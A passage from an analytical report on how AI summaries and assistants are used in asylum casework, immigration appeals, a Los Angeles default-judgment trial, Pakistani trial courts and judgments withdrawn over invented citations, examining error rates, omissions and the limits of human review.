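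None of these laws expressly requires figures for how accurate the caseworker and the system are together. The AI Act makes providers declare the accuracy of a high-risk system, but only for the system itself. Article 14 of the act covers what the system enables a person to do, the British test is whether a person's involvement in the decision was meaningful, and the SCHUFA ruling depends on how much the score matters. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assess their effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the arrangements for human oversight, but it need not show that they work.

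The British regulator's audit advice comes closest, suggesting "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds in misleading data to see whether the reviewer disagrees with the system as she should. This is only advice, but regulators in Britain and the EU could already ask for the results of such tests, because data protection law requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

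## AI summaries in British asylum decisions and appeals

Specialists at the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, check some of the AI summaries that its caseworkers read, which gives a rough idea of how often the summaries are faulty. The Home Office's published evaluation did not test how often caseworkers notice the faults.

If a claimant appeals, the immigration judge may also use AI summaries. People decide both the original claim and the appeal, but each person may be working from a shortened version of the evidence.

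### What the caseworker reads

Caseworkers have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on the claimant's country. Those notes are already summaries of longer reports, so a caseworker who reads only the search tool's answer is reading a summary of a summary. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

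Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, but a summary can still affect the result. In an invented example, Mariam Yousefi, a teacher, flees Afghanistan. She says in her written statement that her brother was arrested in October. On page 12 of the interview transcript she says he was arrested in March, and on page 41 she explains that the Taliban arrested him twice. On page 33 she mentions that she secretly taught girls. The AI summary includes the March arrest but leaves out the October one and the teaching.

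Every sentence in that summary is true, but a caseworker who compares it with her written statement will see a contradiction and may conclude that she invented the arrest. He also won't know about the teaching, which may be her best reason for needing protection. He can get both points right if he reads the whole transcript.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the interview summaries and 95 without them. They reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average with the summaries, a 32 per cent saving, which implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. A separate pilot of the policy search compared 270 cases that used the tool with 214 that did not, and found an average saving of 37 minutes. All these figures relied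 on caseworkers' own reports.

Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation does not give separate figures for the two faults.

The Home Office also had assessors review a sample of the decisions. They approved a similar proportion of those made with and without the tool, which the evaluation treats as a sign that the summaries did not affect quality. But specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so the result can't show how caseworkers would have handled a faulty one, which is what matters for human review.

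The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers after the second phase to check for over-reliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They may have been right, but like the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis, they had no good way of knowing what they would have decided without it. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first phase, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in it.

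### What the checks found after the rollout

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026. Specialists no longer read every summary first. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in the 203 checks specialists made in the first four months, 139 summaries passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. The other 19 were presumably flagged for a second opinion. Specialists reviewed 56 of the failed or flagged summaries a second time, and 30 failed that review.

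Those 30 are about 15 per cent of the whole sample, so the failure rate is 15 or 22 per cent, depending on which review one accepts. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group considers both figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. That may be right, but the comparison is unreliable because the specialists were applying a different test and, in a random sample of this size, chance alone could move the 15 per cent figure by about five points either way.

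In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Specialists now use a form with five criteria, one of which is whether the summary left out the most important facts. A summary fails only if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it two or less for factual consistency, so a bad score for leaving out important facts is not enough to fail it. Yousefi's summary could therefore pass if the specialist found it useful for getting to know the case.

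Open Rights Group's estimate that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of summaries is also uncertain, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The estimate assumes one for each of the roughly 70,000 cases handled between April and July. If the Home Office produced only 20,000, the share would be 1 per cent.

Checking 203 well-chosen summaries can give a decent estimate of the error rate, whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000. But checking such a small share corrects almost none of the errors. If 15 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers received about 10,500 faulty summaries, and the specialists confirmed 30 of them as faulty.

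Caseworkers would have to catch the rest. They can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly cautions that voluntary reporting always misses a lot. Busy caseworkers may correct a mistake and move on. But seven reports is very few if thousands of summaries were faulty, so the count doesn't show that caseworkers are finding the errors.

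The policy search gets even less scrutiny. The minister responsible, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had ended.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than false statements, because a reader can check a false statement against the transcript. If Yousefi's summary wrongly said that her brother was arrested in May, a suspicious caseworker could search the transcript for "May" and find nothing. The date might also conflict with another document. But if the summary left out something important on page 33, a caseworker who did not know what was missing would have to read the whole transcript to find it.

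In the pilot, reviewing a transcript without a summary took about 72 minutes. A caseworker who reads the summary and then reads the transcript just as carefully to find what the summary left out will save no time.

References to the transcript would help with only one of these errors. The Home Office left them out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers complained that this reduced the time they saved. With page numbers, a caseworker could check the March arrest on page 12 in seconds, but he would still have no reference to page 33 or page 41.

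Yousefi could spot the missing facts at once, because she knows what she told the interviewer. Claimants can correct the interview record, but Illingworth points out that they cannot see the summary. Turley confirmed that they "are not specifically told" that AI has been used in considering their claims. Showing claimants the summary would take some time and might start arguments about wording, but they are the people best able to find an omission.

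Three barristers have argued that the secrecy is probably unlawful. In *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, they criticise the safeguards against inaccurate information entering a decision. They also think that denying claimants the chance to correct a summary of their own personal data may breach data protection law. A court might disagree. A caseworker who actually reads the whole file would probably satisfy the UK test of meaningful human involvement.

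### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to read the evidence themselves. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told MPs in *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer, that caseworkers must read all of it before deciding. Quality assessors also check whether the caseworker considered every document. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which cites The Guardian, the Home Office responded to a further Open Rights Group report by saying that trained specialists make the decisions, that it regularly evaluates the tools and that it plans to publish updated results.

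If caseworkers read everything, it is not obvious how the summaries save 23 minutes. Illingworth argues that they save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript, which is a little too strong. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. A caseworker returning to an interview weeks later may also use the summary as a reminder instead of rereading a transcript she once read properly. The evaluation does not show how much of the saving came from faster reading rather than skipped pages, though only skipping pages would hide something the summary left out.

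A trained decision-maker doesn't solve the problem of bad information either, because even a skilled person cannot weigh the school without knowing about it. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove made the general point in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a year before the summaries reached every caseworker.

The Home Office could fairly answer that its caseworkers made plenty of mistakes before they had AI. *Britain's asylum appeals backlog doubles in a year under Labour* (Quinn, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of asylum appeals succeeded in the last three months of 2025, down from 46 per cent a year earlier. The average wait for an appeal was 63 weeks, so officials had probably made most of the decisions being appealed before either tool was in general use. The Refugee Council, a charity, blames poor decision-making.

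This is a worrying record, but 36 per cent is not the error rate of human caseworkers, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal and some win with evidence the caseworker never had. The figure also can't be compared with the failure rate for summaries, because a caseworker can make a right or wrong decision whatever the quality of the summary. A fair comparison would have caseworkers decide the same files with and without the tool, keep the faulty summaries in, and have independent assessors review the decisions.

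The claimed efficiency is also uncertain. Open Rights Group found that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the mean time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing or policy changes, rather than the summaries, could explain the slowdown, but saving minutes on transcripts has not been enough to speed up the whole system.

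### Copilot in the immigration tribunal

If the Home Office refuses Yousefi's claim, she can appeal to a judge in the immigration tribunal. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage judges to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Copilot can outline the case, summarise the bundle (the collected documents from both sides), build a timeline and list the issues in dispute. Judges can then use the list to fill in a decision template.

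In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said this work is done before the hearing so that judges arrive better prepared. Judges may not use AI for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their decisions. The courts service gives a narrower account, describing a tool that mainly transcribes judges' dictated decisions and plays no part in weighing evidence or arguments.

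| Stage | What software can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Summarise the interview and country notes | Decide the claim |
| Preparing the appeal | Outline the case, summarise the bundle, list disputed issues | Choose what to read in full |
| Hearing | Transcribe evidence and turn it into notes, in a pilot | Hear the claimant and other witnesses |
| Writing the appeal decision | Fill in parts of a template, transcribe dictation, look for gaps in a draft | Weigh the evidence, decide and give reasons |

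Listing the disputed issues is closer to analysis than the official division of work suggests, because somebody has to decide that the date of the arrest is an issue and that the secret school is not. A judge can change the list, but she is more likely to correct a badly worded issue than to add one she has never heard of.

Judges can also ask Copilot whether a draft decision has missed anything in the evidence or submissions. This could be very useful, since software does not tire when reading long documents. Copilot may find that the draft omits the school if it checks against the full transcript, but the draft will look complete if it checks against a summary that also omits the school.

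### When both levels miss the same fact

An appeal works best as a check when the judge is unlikely to repeat the caseworker's mistake. Suppose that each level misses a crucial fact in 10 per cent of claims. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(caseworker misses) × P(judge misses, given that the caseworker did)

If the caseworker and the judge each miss the fact in 10 per cent of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss it in 1 per cent, or 10 of 1,000 claims. But if the judge misses 60 per cent of the facts that the caseworker missed, both would miss it in 6 per cent, or 60 claims. The judge would be just as accurate overall in both examples, but the appeal would catch far fewer of the caseworker's errors in the second.

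Similar software could cause this overlap. Two language models may both leave out a brief remark on page 33, especially if both have to reduce 50 pages to one or two. The Home Office's tools run on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, and the judges' assistant comes from Microsoft. This connection does not prove that the tools would omit the same facts, but somebody should test that by running the same transcripts through both.

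The overlap can happen even with completely different software, because the refusal letter is one of the documents before the judge. If the caseworker never learned about the school, the letter will not discuss it, and a list of disputed issues drawn from the letter will probably leave it out too. But the letter will give the apparent contradiction about the two arrests as a reason for refusal, so Yousefi can point to page 41.

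Her lawyer could also notice that the letter ignores page 33, but lawyers are using these tools as well. The Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, has noted that lawyers can use closed tools such as Copilot to summarise documents without making confidential information public, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*. The caseworker, the lawyer and the judge could each read a different summary of the same interview, and all three summaries could omit the school.

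Yousefi's best protection is the hearing, where she can tell the judge about it. The hearing protects someone less if she has no lawyer and does not realise that a detail she mentioned once could decide her case.

The same tribunal has been much stricter about errors that are easy to check. After lawyers cited cases that AI had invented, it changed its judicial review claim form to make them confirm that every case they cite exists, can be found from the citation and supports their argument. Someone would have to read the original to check a promise that a summary contains everything important.

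Forged evidence gives judges another reason to look at original documents. The Upper Tribunal warned in October 2026 that evidence made with AI could become an "existential threat" to immigration appeals (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). A summary of a forged arrest warrant may leave out the unusual stamp or wrong rank that would have shown it was forged.

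### The judiciary's rules and the backlog

On 9 October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Under the statement, AI must not determine the outcome of a case. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI also may not displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Birss was about to succeed Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls, the country's most senior civil judge. Vos expects the public to accept some machine-made decisions in time.

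Judges may use only approved tools, and a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must consider new ones. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the judge responsible must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Pilots tested how much human checking the tools needed.

For a summary, "verified" could mean that the judge has checked each sentence against the documents, which would catch false statements but not omissions. It could also mean that she has read the documents and confirmed that the summary leaves out nothing important. The rule is strict only under the second meaning, but then the summary saves her little time, and saving time is the reason for using the tool.

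Judges are under severe pressure to save time. Quinn reports that 80,333 asylum appeals were waiting at the end of 2025, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Judges must deliver decisions within two weeks of a hearing, and in 2025 the government announced plans for a time limit on some appeals. To use invented reading times, if a bundle took four hours to read and its summary took one, relying on summaries for the whole backlog would save about 241,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of one judge's working time. This illustrates why a judge who verifies everything may look slow.

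Delay harms claimants too. Someone with a good case who waits 63 weeks may spend that time in a hotel, unable to work. If AI helped judges hear twice as many appeals with only a few extra mistakes, many refugees would be better off. But nobody would know how many extra mistakes there were, because the decisions would not show what the AI summaries had left out.

Birss's own use of AI suggests that it is safer for judges to think a case through before consulting AI. Legal Cheek reports that he used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and told an audience that he had known the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. By May 2026 he was uploading judgments for checking only after he had finished writing them, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). In both cases he could judge the output because he had done the thinking first. An immigration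 judge who reads the AI summary before the bundle has not yet done that thinking, and so is less able to judge the summary.

Christopher McNall, a tax judge, also took the safer approach when he used Copilot to summarise documents for a procedural ruling. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that he had read the documents himself and was satisfied that the summaries were accurate. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* records that he disclosed his use of AI, although judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work. An asylum claimant may therefore go through both the initial decision and an appeal without learning that anyone used an AI summary, and so without a chance to ask what it left out.

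### The proposed appeals body

The government wants to move asylum appeals from judges to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, whose decision-makers would be people rather than AI. *Lawyers slam UK government's pitch to establish a non-judge body* (So, 2026) reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described them as trained, independently appointed adjudicators, much like magistrates. In July 2026, the government planned for them to start hearing appeals in 2027. The Immigration and Asylum Bill was still facing opposition in October, when Amnesty UK warned that it would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions.

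The Law Society wants the government to drop the plan. Enny Choudhury of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants expects adjudicators to struggle with complex cases, leading to avoidable mistakes and further appeals. Faster hearings may not help much, since a medical report on torture can take six months or more.

The plans would also require people to make all their claims at once and stop them from raising new matters on appeal, which would make an omission from the first summary more serious. Yousefi mentioned the school at her interview, so it should not count as new, but she might have to find page 33 to prove it. Birss's statement covers AI used by or on behalf of the judiciary. Unless the new authority adopts the same rules, its adjudicators may have no equivalent duty to verify the software's output.

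## Trial courts that use language models

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the debt collection cases filed at Los Angeles County's Superior Court. If a defendant doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which orders the defendant to pay without a trial and can lead to deductions from wages. An asylum claimant who attends an appeal hearing can tell the judge what a summary left out, but nobody argues the defendant's side in a default case, so the court is usually the only check on whether the claim was valid.

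### Four minutes a case

The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and then sues the borrowers. The files averaged about 55 pages. Three law students checked each one separately, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view decided the result. In 4 per cent of the cases, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10 per cent it should have awarded less money, and in 32 per cent the company should have corrected its paperwork before getting a judgment. Some of the cases came from a random sample of requests. Six of those had defects serious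 enough for refusal, but the court had not rejected any requests in the sample on the grounds covered by the audit.

These errors probably came from reviewing 55 pages in four minutes. Automation bias can't explain them, because the attorneys had no software to defer to. Any fair test of AI in this court has to compare it with this kind of hurried review, not with a careful reading of every page.

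### An assistant that cites the file

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a "Default Assistant". It uses GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025. For each requirement, the program first retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and the model picks out relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each quote in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation linked to the remaining quotes. A reviewer can click a link to open the page, usually with the passage highlighted.

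The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training from a court attorney's course. They randomly assigned each student to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and 25.9 per cent faster (about 13 seconds).

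The published rates also allow a rough count of the two kinds of mistake, across 1,428 decisions in each group:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | about 145 | about 75 |

Most of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting paperwork that was in order. That helps the companies, which would otherwise have to refile. Defendants benefit when a reviewer catches a real defect, but the gain there was smaller and less consistent. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests for money, compared with 11 without it, but they caught one fewer of the 19 faults involving the debtor's address. The balance could differ in the real court, which hardly ever rejects anything and so has more missed defects to find.

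### How often the students followed wrong advice

The assistant on its own was right about 93 per cent of the time and made roughly 104 wrong recommendations. To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues counted the wrong recommendations that assisted students accepted where unassisted students got the same requirement right, which excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. Over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, but it occurred across requirements. The students caught most of the assistant's errors.

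Students who used the assistant also introduced new errors. They were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They finished with about 90 errors, compared with the assistant's 104. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, then at least 38 or so of their 90 must have come from rejecting correct advice.

The students used the assistant for one evening and had more than twice as much time as court staff do. Someone who has used it for six months and nearly always found it right may stop clicking on the links. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether this happens.

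### Why checkable citations may work better than explanations

Giving reviewers reasons with a recommendation may make them worse at spotting a bad one. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments, including work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2025), in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that pointed to evidence people could check were more promising, and in some research they reduced over-reliance.

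Suppose a debt buyer sues Daniel Ortiz on 1 March 2024, and the law allows four years from his last payment. The court's language model recommends marking the time limit "satisfied" and explains that Ortiz last paid in June 2020. The explanation sounds as though it has been checked, but a reviewer would have to search 55 pages to confirm it, and with only four minutes she will probably accept it. If the explanation links to page 2 of the complaint, she can see in seconds that the June 2020 date is only the company's allegation.

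Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. A quotation is still useful, because the reviewer can compare it with the original page.

But a link can't lead to a page that the assistant overlooked. If an account statement on page 41 shows that Ortiz last paid in January 2020, the company sued too late, even though the quote from page 2 is genuine. The asylum summaries have the same problem, and *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, describes it for AI-drafted legal documents generally.

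The Los Angeles checklist avoids part of this problem. It has a separate item on whether evidence in a sworn declaration supports the date, so a reviewer knows to expect a second document and can notice if it is missing. An asylum interview has no such list because nobody knows in advance which facts a claimant will mention.

The student trial compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it does not show how much the citations contributed. A third group given the same recommendations without links would have shown that. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues also describe. AI highlighting in legal complaints, which keeps the reader in the original document, cut the students' working time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

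### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe an experiment with 1,559 of the country's trial judges, about half the national total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes and uses footnotes to cite the passages it finds.

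The researchers randomly divided the judges into three groups. The targeted course, six evening lectures with practical exercises, taught judges to use JudgeGPT for particular tasks and check its output against the sources. The general course covered technology and law. The last two columns show average use of JudgeGPT compared with the group that had no access.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
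|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted course | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Training made a large difference to how much judges used JudgeGPT, and it also changed what they used it for. Judges who took the targeted course asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are a particular risk, and more often asked the tool to improve or summarise text. The course treated summarising as fairly safe, which is doubtful because a summary can easily leave out a fact without the reader noticing.

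In nearly 60 per cent of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided what the text should say. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input. All the judges kept the formal power to decide, but this last group of prompts shows that some were delegating much of the thinking to JudgeGPT.

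### The 6.3 per cent increase

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who took the targeted course in spring 2024. The median share was about 20 per cent, which corresponded to 1,848 more resolved cases a year than in a district with no such judges, an increase of 6.3 per cent over the average.

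The increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have had to resolve about 32 per cent more cases over the year. The rise after the course began would have to be even larger, because the yearly totals include January and February, before it started. Yet judges with targeted training sent a little over 200 prompts each on average in their first 40 weeks of access. That is about one prompt for every five cases, since a typical judge in the experiment decides 115 cases a month.

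The result held up when the researchers left out one region at a time and when they reshuffled the treatment at random to see how often chance produced a similar figure. Judges also did not report working longer hours. But comparing districts is less direct than comparing individual judges, and the comparison covers only one year after the training. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges work faster, but the 6.3 per cent figure is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. The estimate that every dollar spent on the tool saved about $38 depends on that figure.

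### What appeal rates can show

Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to check whether the faster decisions were worse. Appeals fell slightly, by less than 1 per cent of the average rate, in districts with more trained judges. The fall is statistically weak, so it is better evidence that appeals did not rise much than that they fell.

An appeal rate depends on how many decisions are wrong and on who decides to challenge them. For every 1,000 decisions,

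appeals = *W* × *a* + (1,000 − *W*) × *b*

where *W* is the number of wrong decisions, *a* is the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision, and *b* is the chance that someone appeals a right one. Suppose that 100 decisions are wrong, and that people appeal 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. That makes 65 appeals. Now suppose that the judge starts using AI and the number of wrong decisions rises to 140, but the judgments are so much better written that only 15 per cent of the people wronged appeal. That makes 64. Appeals have fallen slightly while errors have risen by 40 per cent.

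This is only an illustration, and there is no evidence in the Pakistani data that errors rose by anything like that much. If judges had begun issuing obviously careless decisions, more losing parties would probably have appealed, so the steady appeal rate is mildly reassuring, though it can't rule out errors that the parties didn't notice or couldn't afford to contest. In Los Angeles, most defendants never respond to the original claim, so we could learn almost nothing from a low appeal rate there about the judgments that the audit found to be wrong.

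The outcomes of appeals would be more informative than their number. But the Pakistani figures cover only appeals to other judges within the trial courts, and High Court reversals may take years to appear.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the experiment. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed some of the same pairs, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. This is decent evidence that the writing did not get worse. But a clear, well-argued opinion can still leave out the testimony that should have decided the case. Someone would have to read the files for a random sample of cases to detect that, as the students did in Los Angeles.

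### Two American rulings withdrawn

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. The defence lawyers found the errors and wrote to the judge on 22 July. According to *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they warned him that the errors and related issues had already come up in another securities case in the district. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

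Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers and without telling anyone. Somebody had published an early draft before the usual review.

Something similar happened in Mississippi three weeks later. Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, with an order a law clerk had drafted using the AI tool Perplexity. The defendants filed a motion pointing out the mistakes, and the judge replaced the order within three days. Wingate (2025) said his staff had published an early draft by mistake. Between them, the two rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning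 Up to AI Use*.

Both judges blamed a failure to review the draft, and ordinary citation checks would have caught many of these errors. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final version. This is a sensible check for invented cases and false quotations, but not for omissions.

Both judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view, saying they did not want anyone to rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, had asked them to restore the originals to the record. His request was reasonable, because a ruling clearly marked "withdrawn" would warn other lawyers just as well and would let outsiders study what went wrong. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), the federal courts' administrative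 office told him that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

### Invented precedents in India

In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in southern India, rejected objections to a land survey, citing four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The defendants raised this with the High Court, which could not trace the cases either. According to The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’*, the judge admitted that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed its answers and had not checked them against a legal database.

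The High Court accepted that the trial judge had acted in good faith and let her order stand because the legal principles she had applied were correct. But when the defendants appealed again, the Supreme Court paused the trial in February 2026 and said that a decision based on fake judgments would be "misconduct" and not merely an error. Mishra (2026), in *SC raps trial court for citing AI-generated orders in deciding case*, reports that the justices were worried about how the judge had reached her decision, whether or not the result was right.

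In July 2026, the Supreme Court of India set a general rule on invented precedents in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A company tribunal had relied on such precedents when it opened insolvency proceedings against the firm Essel Infraprojects, and an appeal tribunal had let the order stand. A lawyer for one of the firm's suspended directors raised the problem in the Supreme Court. The justices set aside both rulings and held that a decision based on even "an iota" of such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", as Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*.

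The High Court's approach has some merit. If the order was right, cancelling it delays the case and punishes the winning party for the judge's mistake. Under the Supreme Court's stricter rule, a judgment with forty genuine citations and one invented footnote would have to be cancelled. But a judge who cites four cases she has never read has not given her real reasons, and an appeal court can only guess whether she would have decided the same way without them. The Supreme Court's rule gives judges a strong incentive to check citations. It would be fairer to the parties if it made an exception for fake citations that plainly made no difference to the decision.

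An appeal does not reliably catch invented cases. A High Court confirmed a customs penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a diamond trader, although the official had relied on non-existent cases. The Supreme Court later cancelled the penalty for that reason, according to Yadav in *Supreme Court scraps ₹425 crore penalty over fake citations*.

In the two American cases, the land dispute and the insolvency case, a party or a party's lawyer raised the errors. They had a reason to look up every citation and usually the means to do it. A debtor who never responds to a claim won't check the citations. The known failures therefore probably over-represent disputes with active lawyers and errors that a quick search can expose.

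### How many federal judges use AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 (22.3 per cent) answered. About 38 per cent of those who answered did not use AI in their work, and relatively few used it daily or weekly. According to Williams, 30 per cent used it for legal research.

With so few answers, the share of users is very uncertain. It would be about 14 per cent of the whole sample if none of the judges who ignored the email used AI, and 91 per cent if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges who avoid AI may have been less interested in a survey about it, and some who use it may have preferred not to say so.

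Judges may also not know whether their staff use AI. Before the defence lawyers' letter arrived, Neals could truthfully have said that his chambers did not allow AI for research. Most of the judges surveyed had not been offered training by court administrators or weren't sure whether any was available. In Pakistan, however, training had a large effect on how judges used the tool.

People outside the chambers know even less. A trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI in a case about Texas election law. In February 2026, a federal appeals court reviewing one of his Texas election cases commented on his statement but was not certain that this was the case he had meant, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) shows.

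### Suing a judge over the use of AI

T. Matthew Phillips believed that a Nevada family court judge, Mari Parlade, had let AI decide his motions. She had rejected five of them together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that software had searched for the exact phrase and that the judge had never checked the result. This evidence is weak because a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

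Phillips sued the judge in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. This immunity does not cover acts that are not judicial or acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling made entirely by AI involves no human judgment and so cannot be the act of a judge.

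In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed a suit against a judge over a ruling allegedly made with AI. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes her reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned a case before the defendant judge, and that Phillips did not allege that anything had happened outside that judge's chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for his claim that using AI had taken the judge outside her jurisdiction. Immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought went into it, so even total reliance on AI would not remove it.

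The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether she would have been allowed to. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Phillips may end up worse off, because a magistrate judge separately ordered him to explain why the court should not declare him a vexatious litigant, someone who repeatedly brings baseless cases.

Someone who suspects that a judge has relied on AI still has other remedies, several of which Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* mentions:

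- **A request to the same judge** to correct or withdraw the ruling. This worked within days in New Jersey and Mississippi, where the errors were easy to prove.
- **An appeal** in the state courts. The appeal court can reverse a ruling that rests on an invented case or a missed fact without having to find out whether AI was involved.
- **A writ**, an order from a higher court telling the judge to do something or to stop, which may be available when an ordinary appeal is not.
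- **A disciplinary complaint.** This can have consequences for the judge, but it does not change the ruling, and the person complaining may need evidence of how the judge used AI.

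## Whether the final decision must be human

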